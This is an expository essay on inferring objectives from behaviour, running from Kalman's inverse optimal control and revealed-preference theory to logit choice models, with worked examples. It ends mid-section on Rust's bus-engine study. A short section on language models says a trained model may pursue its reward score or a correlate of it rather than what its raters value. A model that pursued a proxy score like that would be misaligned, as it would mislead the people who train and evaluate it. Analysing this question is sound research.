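# What Classical Inverse Optimal Control Assumed, and Which Assumptions Fail for Learned Agents

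## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse optimal control starts from behaviour and looks for an objective that would explain it. The usual problem in engineering and economics is the reverse, finding the behaviour that best serves a given goal. An objective here is the quantity that an agent (a person, an animal, a machine, a program) supposedly maximises or minimises. It is called a reward or a utility when more is better, and a cost when less is better. Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, when economists were already inferring preferences from purchases under the name of revealed preference. Machine learning took up the problem later, when Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The machine-learning version is called inverse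 reinforcement learning (IRL).

We might guess that a driver chooses a route to work in order to arrive as soon as possible. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, used GPS devices to record the routes people drove around Minneapolis and St. Paul over eight to thirteen weeks. They compared these with the fastest routes, using travel times from the same cars. About 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. The figure was 13.5% for commutes, which are usually longer and offer more alternatives. In almost 90% of cases, though, the chosen route was less than five minutes slower than the fastest. Time evidently matters to these drivers, but so does something else, and the routes alone don't show what it is. Zhu and Levinson mention dropping off a child, a quick stop for coffee, or a liking for some other feature of the road.

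Inferring an objective is harder when something other than a preference could explain the behaviour. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of route and activity choice, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) consider a traveller who bypasses a toll road. The traveller may mind the price, but other possible explanations are a school deadline, the lack of a suitable vehicle, incomplete information about the roads, congestion caused by other people, or a gap in the GPS trace. A reward function with no restrictions on its form can fit the data equally well whichever of the six explanations is true. The explanations lead to different predictions when conditions change. For example, if the toll falls, a traveller who minded the price will return to the road, but one who had never heard of it will not.

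### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economists' and the machine-learning versions of the problem, builds both on it. At each step the agent is in a state s, which for a driver might be the current stretch of road, and takes an action a, such as a turn. The dynamics, p(s'|s,a), give the probability that the next state is s'. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

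The forward problem takes r, p and γ as given and asks for the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The standard way to solve it is to work out how good each state is when the agent acts optimally from there on. That value, V(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s'. The quantity in brackets is usually written Q(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q.

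*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) models the world's road network as a Markov decision process with 200 million states. States are road segments and actions are turns. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and the process stops at the destination, so the forward problem is to find the path with the highest total reward.

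In the inverse problem, the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and what the agent did, but not the reward r. A reward rationalises the behaviour if the behaviour is optimal under it. Many methods find such a reward by solving the forward problem repeatedly. They start with a candidate reward, compute the policy that would follow from it, compare that policy with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the reward. If drivers make fewer U-turns than the policy predicts, the next candidate gives U-turns a lower reward.

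Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward with 360 million adjustable parameters from 110 million training trips. On a separate set of driving trips worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched the driver's route 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like unpaved roads raised that to 42.8%, and the inferred reward raised it to 49.6%, though about half of the drivers' routes still differed from the predicted one. The trips also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so part of the agreement may reflect drivers following its directions.

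How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform a task as well as an expert. They showed that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for imitation, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is not enough for someone who wants to understand what the agent is after, because that person needs the inferred reward to be correct or nearly so.

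### Choice models, and two ways to go wrong

An observer cannot infer an objective from any amount of behaviour without assuming how the two are linked. This assumed link is the choice model (Skalse and Abate call it the "behavioural model"), and the inferred objective can depend heavily on it.

Suppose a driver can pay a $2 toll to cross a bridge or take a free road that is ten minutes slower, and that the driver's cost is money spent plus w dollars for each minute of travel. If the driver always takes the free road, and the choice model is exact optimality, then saving ten minutes is worth at most $2 to this driver. The observer can therefore infer only that w is at most 20 cents.

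Now let the driver take the free road on 73% of mornings. An exact optimiser would mix like this only if the two routes were equally good, which puts w at exactly 20 cents. The usual alternative is softmax choice, also called logit or Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its scaled value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/σ)

The sum runs over all available actions a', and σ sets the amount of noise. Choices are nearly always optimal when σ is tiny and nearly random when it is huge. In the bridge example, the 73% implies that (2 − 10w)/σ is about 1. If σ is $1, then w is 10 cents a minute; if σ is 50 cents, w is 15 cents. Changing only the assumptions has now given three different values of the driver's time from the same mornings.

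The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust explain that economists typically suppose the agent chooses with full consistency and that choices look random because the observer misses some of the considerations, while IRL researchers tend to build the randomness into the policy. Both approaches can give the same softmax formula. Simulating realistic traffic does not require separating the sources of noise. The simulations in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* multiply expected travel times by random factors to represent personal preferences, incomplete knowledge of the network and irrational behaviour together. Anyone trying to infer what drivers want has to separate these, because the objective should include preferences but not mistakes.

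Identification is the question of whether ideal, unlimited data would determine a single objective or only narrow the possibilities to a set. If the fastest route from home to work is also the shortest, no number of commutes along it will show whether the driver minimises time or distance.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the choice model or dynamics that the observer assumed and those that produced the data. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that the person wanted a walk, when they actually wanted a drink.

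The right extra data can resolve a failure of identification. For example, one morning of roadworks might distinguish a preference for saving time from a preference for shorter distances. Misspecification is worse, because more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes she is optimal apart from softmax noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for the immediate present, never does. Alice is a toy example, but Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

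Accurate prediction also does little to rule out a wrong objective. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days.

Something similar happened in Google Maps, whose data wrongly marked a stretch of road in Nottingham as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The stretch therefore carried a heavy penalty, but drivers used it anyway, so the fitted model compensated with a large positive reward on that segment. The reward correctly repaired the routing, but it would be absurd to conclude from it that drivers in Nottingham enjoy that stretch of road.

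### Six assumptions

Classical work relied on many assumptions to make the inverse problem tractable. Not every author made all the assumptions below, and some relaxed one while depending more heavily on another.

1. The observer knows the dynamics, and the agent's beliefs about them are correct.
2. The observer knows the form of the objective and lacks only some numbers in it.
3. The agent optimises, either exactly or with noise of a known kind.
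4. The observer sees what the agent sees.
5. There is one agent, with one unchanging objective.
6. The agent does not behave differently because someone is observing it.

The first assumption is often part of the definition of IRL. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes IRL as learning a reward given the system's dynamics and an expert's behaviour. The second half of this assumption is that the agent's beliefs match the true dynamics. Economists call this rational expectations, and the walker at the closed café violates it. Abbeel and Ng's version of the second assumption is typical. They take the expert's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights are unknown.

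Relaxing either the third or the fourth assumption can explain why choices look random. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) keeps drivers perfectly optimal and attributes the apparent randomness to a part of the reward that the observer can't see. But if unseen considerations can explain any departure from the best route, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake.

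Barnes and colleagues partly relax the fifth assumption, that everyone shares one reward, by fitting a separate reward for each region in Google Maps. Performance drops when they apply one region's reward in another, which suggests that local preferences differ. They still assume one reward for everyone within a region, whether hurrying or sightseeing, and name personalisation as a possible next step.

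Papers in this literature rarely mention the sixth assumption, probably because it seems so safe in the settings they study. The drivers in Zhu and Levinson's study had GPS devices in their cars, and there is little reason to think the devices changed their routes to work. Inferring a taste for gentle braking would be less safe if the drivers' insurer based premiums on how they braked, because they might brake gently just to lower their premiums.

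### Whose objective?

The same inverse question now comes up in three places with language models, and answering it in one does not answer it in the others.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers an objective from the choices of human raters. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives higher scores to the responses raters preferred, and then train a language model to score well on it. In the inverse problem, the rater is the agent, the choices are the behaviour, and the reward model is an estimate of what the rater values.

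With AI feedback, a language model makes the picks instead of a person. Developers can fit a reward model to these picks in the same way, but the rater was itself trained and follows instructions that somebody wrote. It is therefore no longer obvious whether the picks express the objective of the rater model, the person who wrote its instructions, or the people whose text and judgements shaped it.

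The remaining place is the study of a finished model, where a researcher observes what a trained language model does and asks what objective, if any, would rationalise it. The agent is the trained model, and its objective need not match the reward model's scores. Training rewarded the model for scoring well, but that doesn't settle whether it ended up pursuing the score, something that correlated with the score during training, or nothing stable enough to count as an objective.

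These uses differ in how much error they can tolerate. A reward model can misdescribe its raters and still help produce a good assistant, much as the odd reward on the Nottingham gate produced good directions, as long as it isn't wrong about the responses that training goes on to favour. But when a researcher wants to know what a trained model is pursuing, as in the case Skalse and Abate describe, a false objective fails its purpose even if it predicts behaviour well.

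## What did control engineers assume?

By the early 1960s, control engineers could compute the best controller for a quadratic cost (one built from squares and products of the variables), but they had no good way to choose the cost. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes designers who tried one cost after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real criterion was the designer's judgement. That suggested starting with a controller and asking which cost it minimises.

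Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, posed this problem and found methods for some simple cases. A year later, Kalman's paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* solved it for a class of controllers. Kalman asked whether a given linear feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost. "Feedback law" is the engineers' term for a policy, here one that controls a machine or process (a "plant"). A heater follows a linear law if its output rises by a fixed amount for every degree the room falls below 20°C.

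The inverse problem began as a way to check machines whose purpose their designers already knew. In *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, Yokoyama (1969) gives one reason for studying the problem, which is that it separates control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not.

### Kalman's five assumptions

The list of state variables is x, their rates of change are x', and the control is u. Obermayer and Muckler restate Kalman's assumptions, each of which serves a purpose in the argument.

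1. The plant is linear with constant coefficients: x' = Ax + Bu. Under a quadratic cost, the lowest cost achievable from state x is then also quadratic, xᵀPx. Bellman's equation, which normally has a whole function as its unknown, becomes algebra about the matrix P.
2. The control law is linear and constant: u = −Kx. The behaviour to be explained shrinks to a short list of gains. Quadratic costs with no deadline always lead to laws of this form, so there is no point in testing any other.
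3. The controller can measure every state variable directly. The best control then depends only on the present state. Otherwise the controller has to estimate the missing variables from the others, and its behaviour reflects the estimation as well as the cost.
4. The cost is quadratic with constant coefficients: the integral over time of xᵀQx + ru². The unknown is now a table of weights, Q, and one number, r.
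5. There is a single control variable. Only the size of Q relative to r matters, and a single complex number describes the effect of the feedback at each frequency, which makes the test below possible.

Kalman also took A and B as known, which is reasonable for someone who built the plant. Finally, he required the plant to be controllable, meaning that some control can move it from any state to any other in finite time, and the system to be observable, meaning roughly that no part of the state can change without a detectable effect. Obermayer and Muckler explain why restrictions of this kind are needed. With a suitable loss function, any control system is optimal, even an unstable one, so without restrictions on the cost the answer to Kalman's question would always be yes.

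### The return difference

Kalman's answer uses a quantity that engineers already worked with. Cut the feedback loop where the control enters the plant, and inject a signal that oscillates at frequency ω. The signal passes through the plant and the controller and comes back to the cut multiplied by −L(iω), where

L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B

is the loop gain. What went in minus what came back is 1 + L(iω) times the original signal, and this factor is the return difference. Given the conditions above, a stabilising law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

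|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

One direction of the proof is easy to see. If the law is optimal, the equation for P can be rearranged into

r|1 + L(iω)|² = r + (a term in Q)

where the extra term is the state cost of the oscillation that a unit control signal at that frequency sets up in the plant. A cost that never rewards deviation makes this term zero or positive, so the return difference can't fall below 1.

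In engineering terms, the condition requires feedback to reduce the effect of variations in the plant's components at every frequency, which engineers wanted from feedback anyway. Graphically, the curve that L(iω) traces in the complex plane as ω varies (the Nyquist plot) must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on −1.

### One variable, worked through

Take a plant with one state variable, x' = ax + bu, a law u = −kx, and the cost ∫(qx² + ru²)dt. Suppose the lowest achievable cost from x is px². Bellman's equation in continuous time requires that, under the best control, the cost paid now exactly balances the fall in the cost still to come:

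0 = min over u of [ qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(bp/r)x, so k = bp/r. Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation for p:

q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0

The inverse problem starts from k. Replacing p by rk/b leaves

q/r = k² − 2ak/b

When a = b = 1, the deviation x grows exponentially without control. Under the control law, x' = (1 − k)x, so any gain above 1 stabilises the plant. A gain of 3 gives q/r = 9 − 6 = 3, so the law is optimal for a cost function that weights squared deviation three times as heavily as squared control. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the plant, but it gives q/r = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, so it is not optimal for any q ≥ 0.

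The reason shows up in the totals that each law accumulates when the plant starts at x = 1.

| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared control | Implied q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

A gain of 1.5 does worse than a gain of 2 in both columns. The weaker correction lets the deviation last so long that the total effort is higher, so no weighting of the two makes it optimal. From 2 upwards, a higher gain reduces deviation but takes more effort, so each gain is optimal for some weighting. When q = 0, deviation carries no penalty and doing nothing takes no effort, so k = 2 is optimal only among the laws that stabilise the plant.

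The frequency condition gives the same threshold. Here L(s) = kb/(s − a), so

|1 + L(iω)|² = (ω² + (bk − a)²) / (ω² + a²)

The return difference has magnitude at least 1 at every frequency when (bk − a)² ≥ a². With a = b = 1 and a stabilising gain, this requires k ≥ 2. At k = 1.5, the magnitude is only 0.5 for very slow signals, so a 1% change in a shifts the plant's steady response to a constant push by about 2%, compared with about 0.5% at k = 3.

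Kalman's theory can therefore show that no such objective exists. A procedure that only searches for the best-fitting q ≥ 0 would choose q = 0 for the gain of 1.5, predict a gain of 2, and treat the difference as error. For some plants, however, the theory can't rule out any positive gain. If a is negative, so that the deviation dies away by itself, and b is positive, the formula gives a positive q for every positive gain. For example, if a room drifts back to a comfortable temperature on its own, any proportional heater would be optimal for some such objective.

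### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Jameson and Kreindler extended the theory in 1973 to several control variables and to systems that change over time. With several controls, a law can fail to be optimal in a new way. Suppose each of two controls sets the velocity of one coordinate of a point, x₁' = u₁ and x₂' = u₂, and the law is u₁ = −x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂. The point spirals in to the target, but no quadratic cost of Kalman's form makes this law optimal. The lowest achievable cost from each starting point forms a quadratic bowl over the plane. An optimal law for this system moves the point down the bowl in the steepest direction, with steepness measured relative to the penalty on each control, and a point moving that way can't spiral around the bottom.

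Allowing costs of any shape has the opposite effect. In *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, Casti (1974) derived a differential equation that a cost must satisfy for a given control law to be optimal, whether the dynamics are linear or nonlinear. Casti added that the equation has limited value unless the form of the cost is restricted. A later version, *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980), gives the exact conditions under which two different costs lead to the same law. The same problem arises when asking whether behaviour can identify a single objective.

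The quadratic form is not entirely arbitrary, at least for linear laws. Yokoyama showed that, within a class of polynomial costs, if the plant is linear and controllable, the law is linear, and the control enters the cost as a square, then a non-negative cost must also be quadratic in the state. Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems* (about 1977), allowed the control to enter as a higher even power, such as u⁴. A linear law can then be optimal only if the state part of the cost is homogeneous of the same degree. With u⁴, for example, doubling every state variable must multiply the state part by sixteen. Most costs that meet this condition still lead to nonlinear laws.

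One-variable plants are an exception, so we can retry the failed gain. With the cost ∫(qx⁴ + u⁴)dt and a = b = 1, the same steps as before give q = 3k⁴ − 4k³. At k = 1.5, q is about 1.7, which is positive, so the law that no quadratic cost could explain is optimal for a quartic one. A quartic cost penalises large pushes far more than small ones, which favours gentle corrections. Brockett's version of the frequency test gives the same result. Its forbidden disc shrinks as the power rises, and the lowest acceptable gain in this example falls from 2 for the quadratic cost to 4/3 for the quartic. Any stabilising gain passes if the power is high enough. Kalman's "no such objective" therefore means only that no objective of the assumed form exists.

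### From controllers to people

Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the theory to human operators. In the experiments they drew on, a person watched an error on a display and moved a control to cancel it. Other researchers had already fitted linear equations to these responses, so the person could be treated as the controller in Kalman's problem. Each candidate cost was a weighted sum of the squared error and the squared control, with the control's weight fixed at 1. For the more complex models, the cost also included squares of other state variables. Obermayer and Muckler excluded products of different variables because the equations could determine only as many weights as there were state variables.

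The simplest model describes the operator as a gain with a lag. Obermayer and Muckler treated the lag as the plant and the gain as the control law, which gives the formula above with the sign of *a* reversed. When the gain is high, the implied weight on error is roughly the square of the product of gain and bandwidth (the range of frequencies the person can follow). Elkind and Forgie had found in 1959 that this product stays nearly constant across different signals, and Obermayer and Muckler took that as encouraging evidence that operators pursue a constant objective. The evidence is weak, though, because with the sign of *a* reversed the weight is positive for any positive gain, so the test could not have failed.

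In the more complex models it often failed. Several weights were negative, as if the operator wanted more of some kind of error, and the weights were largely inconsistent. In one data set, the weight on the third state variable was negative in all eight conditions. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that the fitted equations had missed some of what people respond to, such as how fast the error is changing, rather than concluding that the operators had no objective. In one case, they showed that adding a moderate response of this sort made the weights acceptable. They also suggested that people might minimise the absolute error instead of its square. And the instructions were vague enough that each person may have been doing a different task.

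All of these explanations for a negative weight are plausible. With so many possibilities, the researchers could learn little about people from the result that had made Kalman's theory informative about machines. They had also left the operator's reaction delay out of the model because they assumed it was inadvertent and not part of an attempt to track well. This meant deciding beforehand which parts of the operator's behaviour were mistakes, which isn't necessary with a machine.

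Later work on human movement kept Kalman's question (*The Inactivation Principle*, a paper on arm movements, cites it) but changed the method. Researchers now choose a list of plausible cost terms and fit a weight to each by solving the forward problem repeatedly, as in the Google Maps work. This method handles nonlinear bodies and complicated costs, but it always returns some set of weights. Researchers therefore have to use the size of the remaining error to judge whether the behavior fits any cost of the assumed form, as Kalman did with the return difference.

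Mombaur, Laumond and Yoshida (2010), in *An Optimal Control-Based Formulation to Determine Natural Locomotor Paths for Humanoid Robots*, looked for the principles behind human walking paths so that robots could plan similar ones. Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti (2015), in *Generation of human walking paths*, review this line of work. In an early model, people move like a unicycle, always in the direction they face, and minimise changes in the curvature of their path. Mombaur's group also allowed sideways movement and added total time to the cost. They first chose the weights from observation and numerical trials, and later fitted them to recorded paths.

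Papadopoulos and colleagues then recorded about a thousand paths from seven people, who walked from a fixed start through a small porch placed at 12 positions and turned to 12 angles. Their cost function combines energy with position relative to the target, and it reproduced the paths better than two earlier solutions, as measured by the Fréchet distance. This is roughly the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers following the two paths. They left out targets behind the starting point and targets that would require sidesteps, where a unicycle is a poor model of a person. They also modelled only the shape of the path, because walking speeds ranged from 0.61 to 1.69 metres per second.

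The arm study by Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, took more care to tell the candidate costs apart. When people reach for a point, several quite different costs predict nearly the same movement. So Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a tall vertical bar, at any height they liked. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, 2,000 in all. The eight candidate costs were:

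- jerkiness of the hand's path
- jerkiness of the joint angles
- acceleration of the joint angles
- torque at the joints
- change in torque
- mechanical energy
- neural effort
- length of the path in a geometry based on kinetic energy

For 15 of the 20 people, the best fit was essentially a mixture of mechanical energy and smooth joint movement. On average across all 20, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. The average error per person ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm, on movements of roughly 30 to 70 cm. Berret and colleagues then fixed one mixture for everybody, to avoid overfitting, and compared it with each cost alone. Joint smoothness alone predicted the height of the touch best, with an error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy. But some of the paths it predicted curved the wrong way, and those predicted by energy alone curved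 too much, so only the mixture got both the height and the curve about right.

Two people touched the bar at widely varying heights, and the method gave energy no weight for them. Berret and colleagues took this as a sign that the method can detect people who are optimising something else. The fitting errors for these two people, 6.1 and 6.2 cm, were among the largest, but a third person had the largest error, so a poor fit doesn't reliably identify someone with a different objective.

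The mixture has also had less support in other studies. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a composite cost predicted arm paths with an average error of 5.5 cm. The error was 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost, which depends only on the motion, and the difference was not significant. Energy alone gave an error of 15.5 cm. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the wider literature for loose fits. It cites an earlier study whose joint angles were off by about 7 degrees on average, and by more than 15 for some joints, even in simple reaches. It adds that many other studies make no quantitative comparison between model and movement.

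Recent work tries to improve the fit by letting the weights change during the movement. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven candidate costs, to see whether one cost function can explain everyone's reaches without a separate fit for each person or posture. The reaches in Berret's experiment lasted about 0.7 seconds. Letting the weights change within so short a time adds many parameters to the model, so a close fit is weaker evidence that the person was minimising that cost.

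## What did economists assume?

Kalman knew the equations of the machine, but an economist studying a shopper usually has only a list of prices and purchases. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on such lists, since nobody could measure the utility that shoppers supposedly maximise. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, Samuelson required that a shopper who picks A when B is affordable never pick B when A is affordable. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended this condition from pairs of baskets to longer chains, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and showed that a shopper who avoids all such cycles behaves as if maximising a utility function.

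Houthakker's result requires knowing what the shopper would buy at every possible price, while Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem requires only a finite list of purchases. In 1982, Hal Varian put Afriat's condition into the form economists now use, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

### Two purchases that contradict each other

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives a compact statement of the axiom and the theorem. In purchase t, the prices are pₜ and the buyer takes the bundle xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ. The buyer directly reveals a preference for xₜ over another bundle xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more, so that pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. A chain of such comparisons also counts as a revealed preference. GARP then requires:

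if the buyer reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

When the buyer took xₛ, the preferred bundle xₜ must not have been cheaper. Otherwise the buyer could have bought xₜ and had money left over.

Afriat's theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ positive, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
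- There is a continuous, increasing, concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget.

Here uₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar when that bundle was bought. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can check them quickly.

Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 coffees and 4 teas. A basket of 4 coffees and 2 teas would have cost $8. The next week coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 coffees and 2 teas, when the first basket would have cost $8. Each week the shopper passed over the other basket although it was cheaper. Afriat's inequalities become

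u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂

and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No increasing utility function over coffee and tea rationalises these two purchases.

Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious such a violation is. The index counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and it equals the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In this example it is 8/10, or 0.8. People often take this to mean that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of the budget, but Andrews mentions substantive objections to the common interpretations. The index can also miss a violation. If both drinks had cost $1 in the first week, both baskets would have cost $6 that week and the choices would still contradict each other, but any e below 1 would remove the contradiction, so the index would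 be 1. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In the original example, a trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper in the week when the shopper pays $10, making $4 on sales of $20.

Passing the test doesn't reveal much about the utility function. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 coffees and 3 teas in the first week, and 3 coffees and 4 teas in the second. Each basket would have cost $11 in the other week, which is over budget, so GARP holds and the purchases are consistent with maximising utility. But Afriat's inequalities allow u₁ to be higher than, lower than or equal to u₂, so the purchases don't show which basket the shopper prefers.

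Compared with Kalman's theory, this one assumes very little about the form of the objective. Requiring the utility function to be concave does not restrict which purchases the theory can fit, because if any utility function without satiation fits them, a concave one does too. The strong assumptions are that the economist knows the shopper's budget and everything that was for sale, that the shopper's tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next, and that there is no noise. The coffee-and-tea shopper's purchases would violate GARP in the same way if the shopper had guests in the second week or misread a price label. The shopper also bought more of whichever drink was more expensive, perhaps taking price as a sign of quality. That would be sensible, but the theory cannot represent it because it describes baskets only by their quantities.

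### Does choice reveal preference?

Amartya Sen questioned whether preferences can be inferred from choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. No single ranking of an apple and nothing fits both choices, yet the guest is behaving reasonably. The guest may well want the last apple and leave it to be polite. Sen had argued since the 1970s that people often knowingly choose something other than what they would most like because of manners, duty or a promise.

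The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and a guest who ranks the acts that way is consistent. But an economist who is free to redescribe the options after every contradiction can make any choices look consistent. Obermayer and Muckler had the same problem with control systems, since every such system is optimal for some loss. The economist therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between options may matter, and that decision requires some knowledge of table manners because the guest's choices can't settle it.

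Other economists reply that "preference" is only a name for the ranking that fits the choices, not a claim about what the guest wants. That position is reasonable for forecasting how many apples will be left, but someone can't hold it while using the choices to find out what would be good for the guest, as economists do when they calculate the benefit of a policy from people's purchases.

### McFadden's unseen shock

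GARP also can't explain why people who face the same prices choose differently. In Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden recalls starting in the mid-1960s from the observation that tastes vary. When the price of an option rises, some people switch before others do. An economist who knows the attributes of the options, but not each person's tastes, can therefore predict the probability of each choice.

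The utility of option i is vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ depends on things the economist can measure, such as cost and travel time, and εᵢ is a shock that the person knows but the economist can't see. The person always picks the option with the highest utility. To get a formula for the choice probabilities, economists assumed that the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, for which the probability of a shock below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

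If the shock to option i equals z, then option i wins when every other shock εⱼ is below z + vᵢ − vⱼ. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over z gives

P(i) = ∫ e^(−z) exp(−S e^(−z)) dz, where S = Σ exp(vⱼ − vᵢ)

and the sum includes option i itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = e^(−z) turns this into the integral of e^(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Therefore

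P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

If the shocks have scale σ instead of 1, each v becomes v/σ. This is the softmax formula, derived for a person who never makes a mistake. With two options, it is also the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit reward models. Economists assume Gumbel shocks mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust point out that other natural choices, such as normally distributed shocks, give no such formula and need much more computation.

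The formula implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, since dividing P(i) by P(j) gives exp((vᵢ − vⱼ)/σ). Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard counterexample is a town where half the commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If we treat the blue bus as a new option, just as attractive as the red one, the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so driving falls from 50% to 33% even though only the color of some buses has changed. In reality, half the commuters would still drive and the other half would be split between the red and blue buses.

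The mistake is assuming that the shocks are independent, because whatever unseen reason someone has for liking the red bus applies to the blue bus too. Later models let similar options share part of their shock, but then the economist has to specify which options are similar.

McFadden tested the approach on a form of transport that didn't exist yet, the BART rail system that the San Francisco area was building. In 1972 and 1973, McFadden's team surveyed people about their travel and used their existing choices to predict that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%. In 1975, with the trains running, the actual share was 6.2%.

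McFadden admits that the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus once BART opened. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would cause a model to overestimate bus use, since a train is a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, though it may not have caused the error here. Errors in different parts of the model can cancel out in a total, so one accurate total is limited evidence that the utilities were right.

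### Harold Zurcher's buses

Commuters can choose again every morning, but many decisions change the options available later. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended McFadden's approach to such decisions by studying Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace the engines. Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and the date of every repair. Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest buses, which provided 8,156 monthly decisions.

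The state x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, in 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it:

- keep: reward −c(x) + ε₀
- replace: reward −RC + ε₁, and the mileage returns to zero

RC is the cost of replacement. The other cost, c(x), is how much more it costs to run a bus at mileage x than one with a new engine. It includes Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no data on running costs or breakdowns, and wanted to infer c from Zurcher's decisions.

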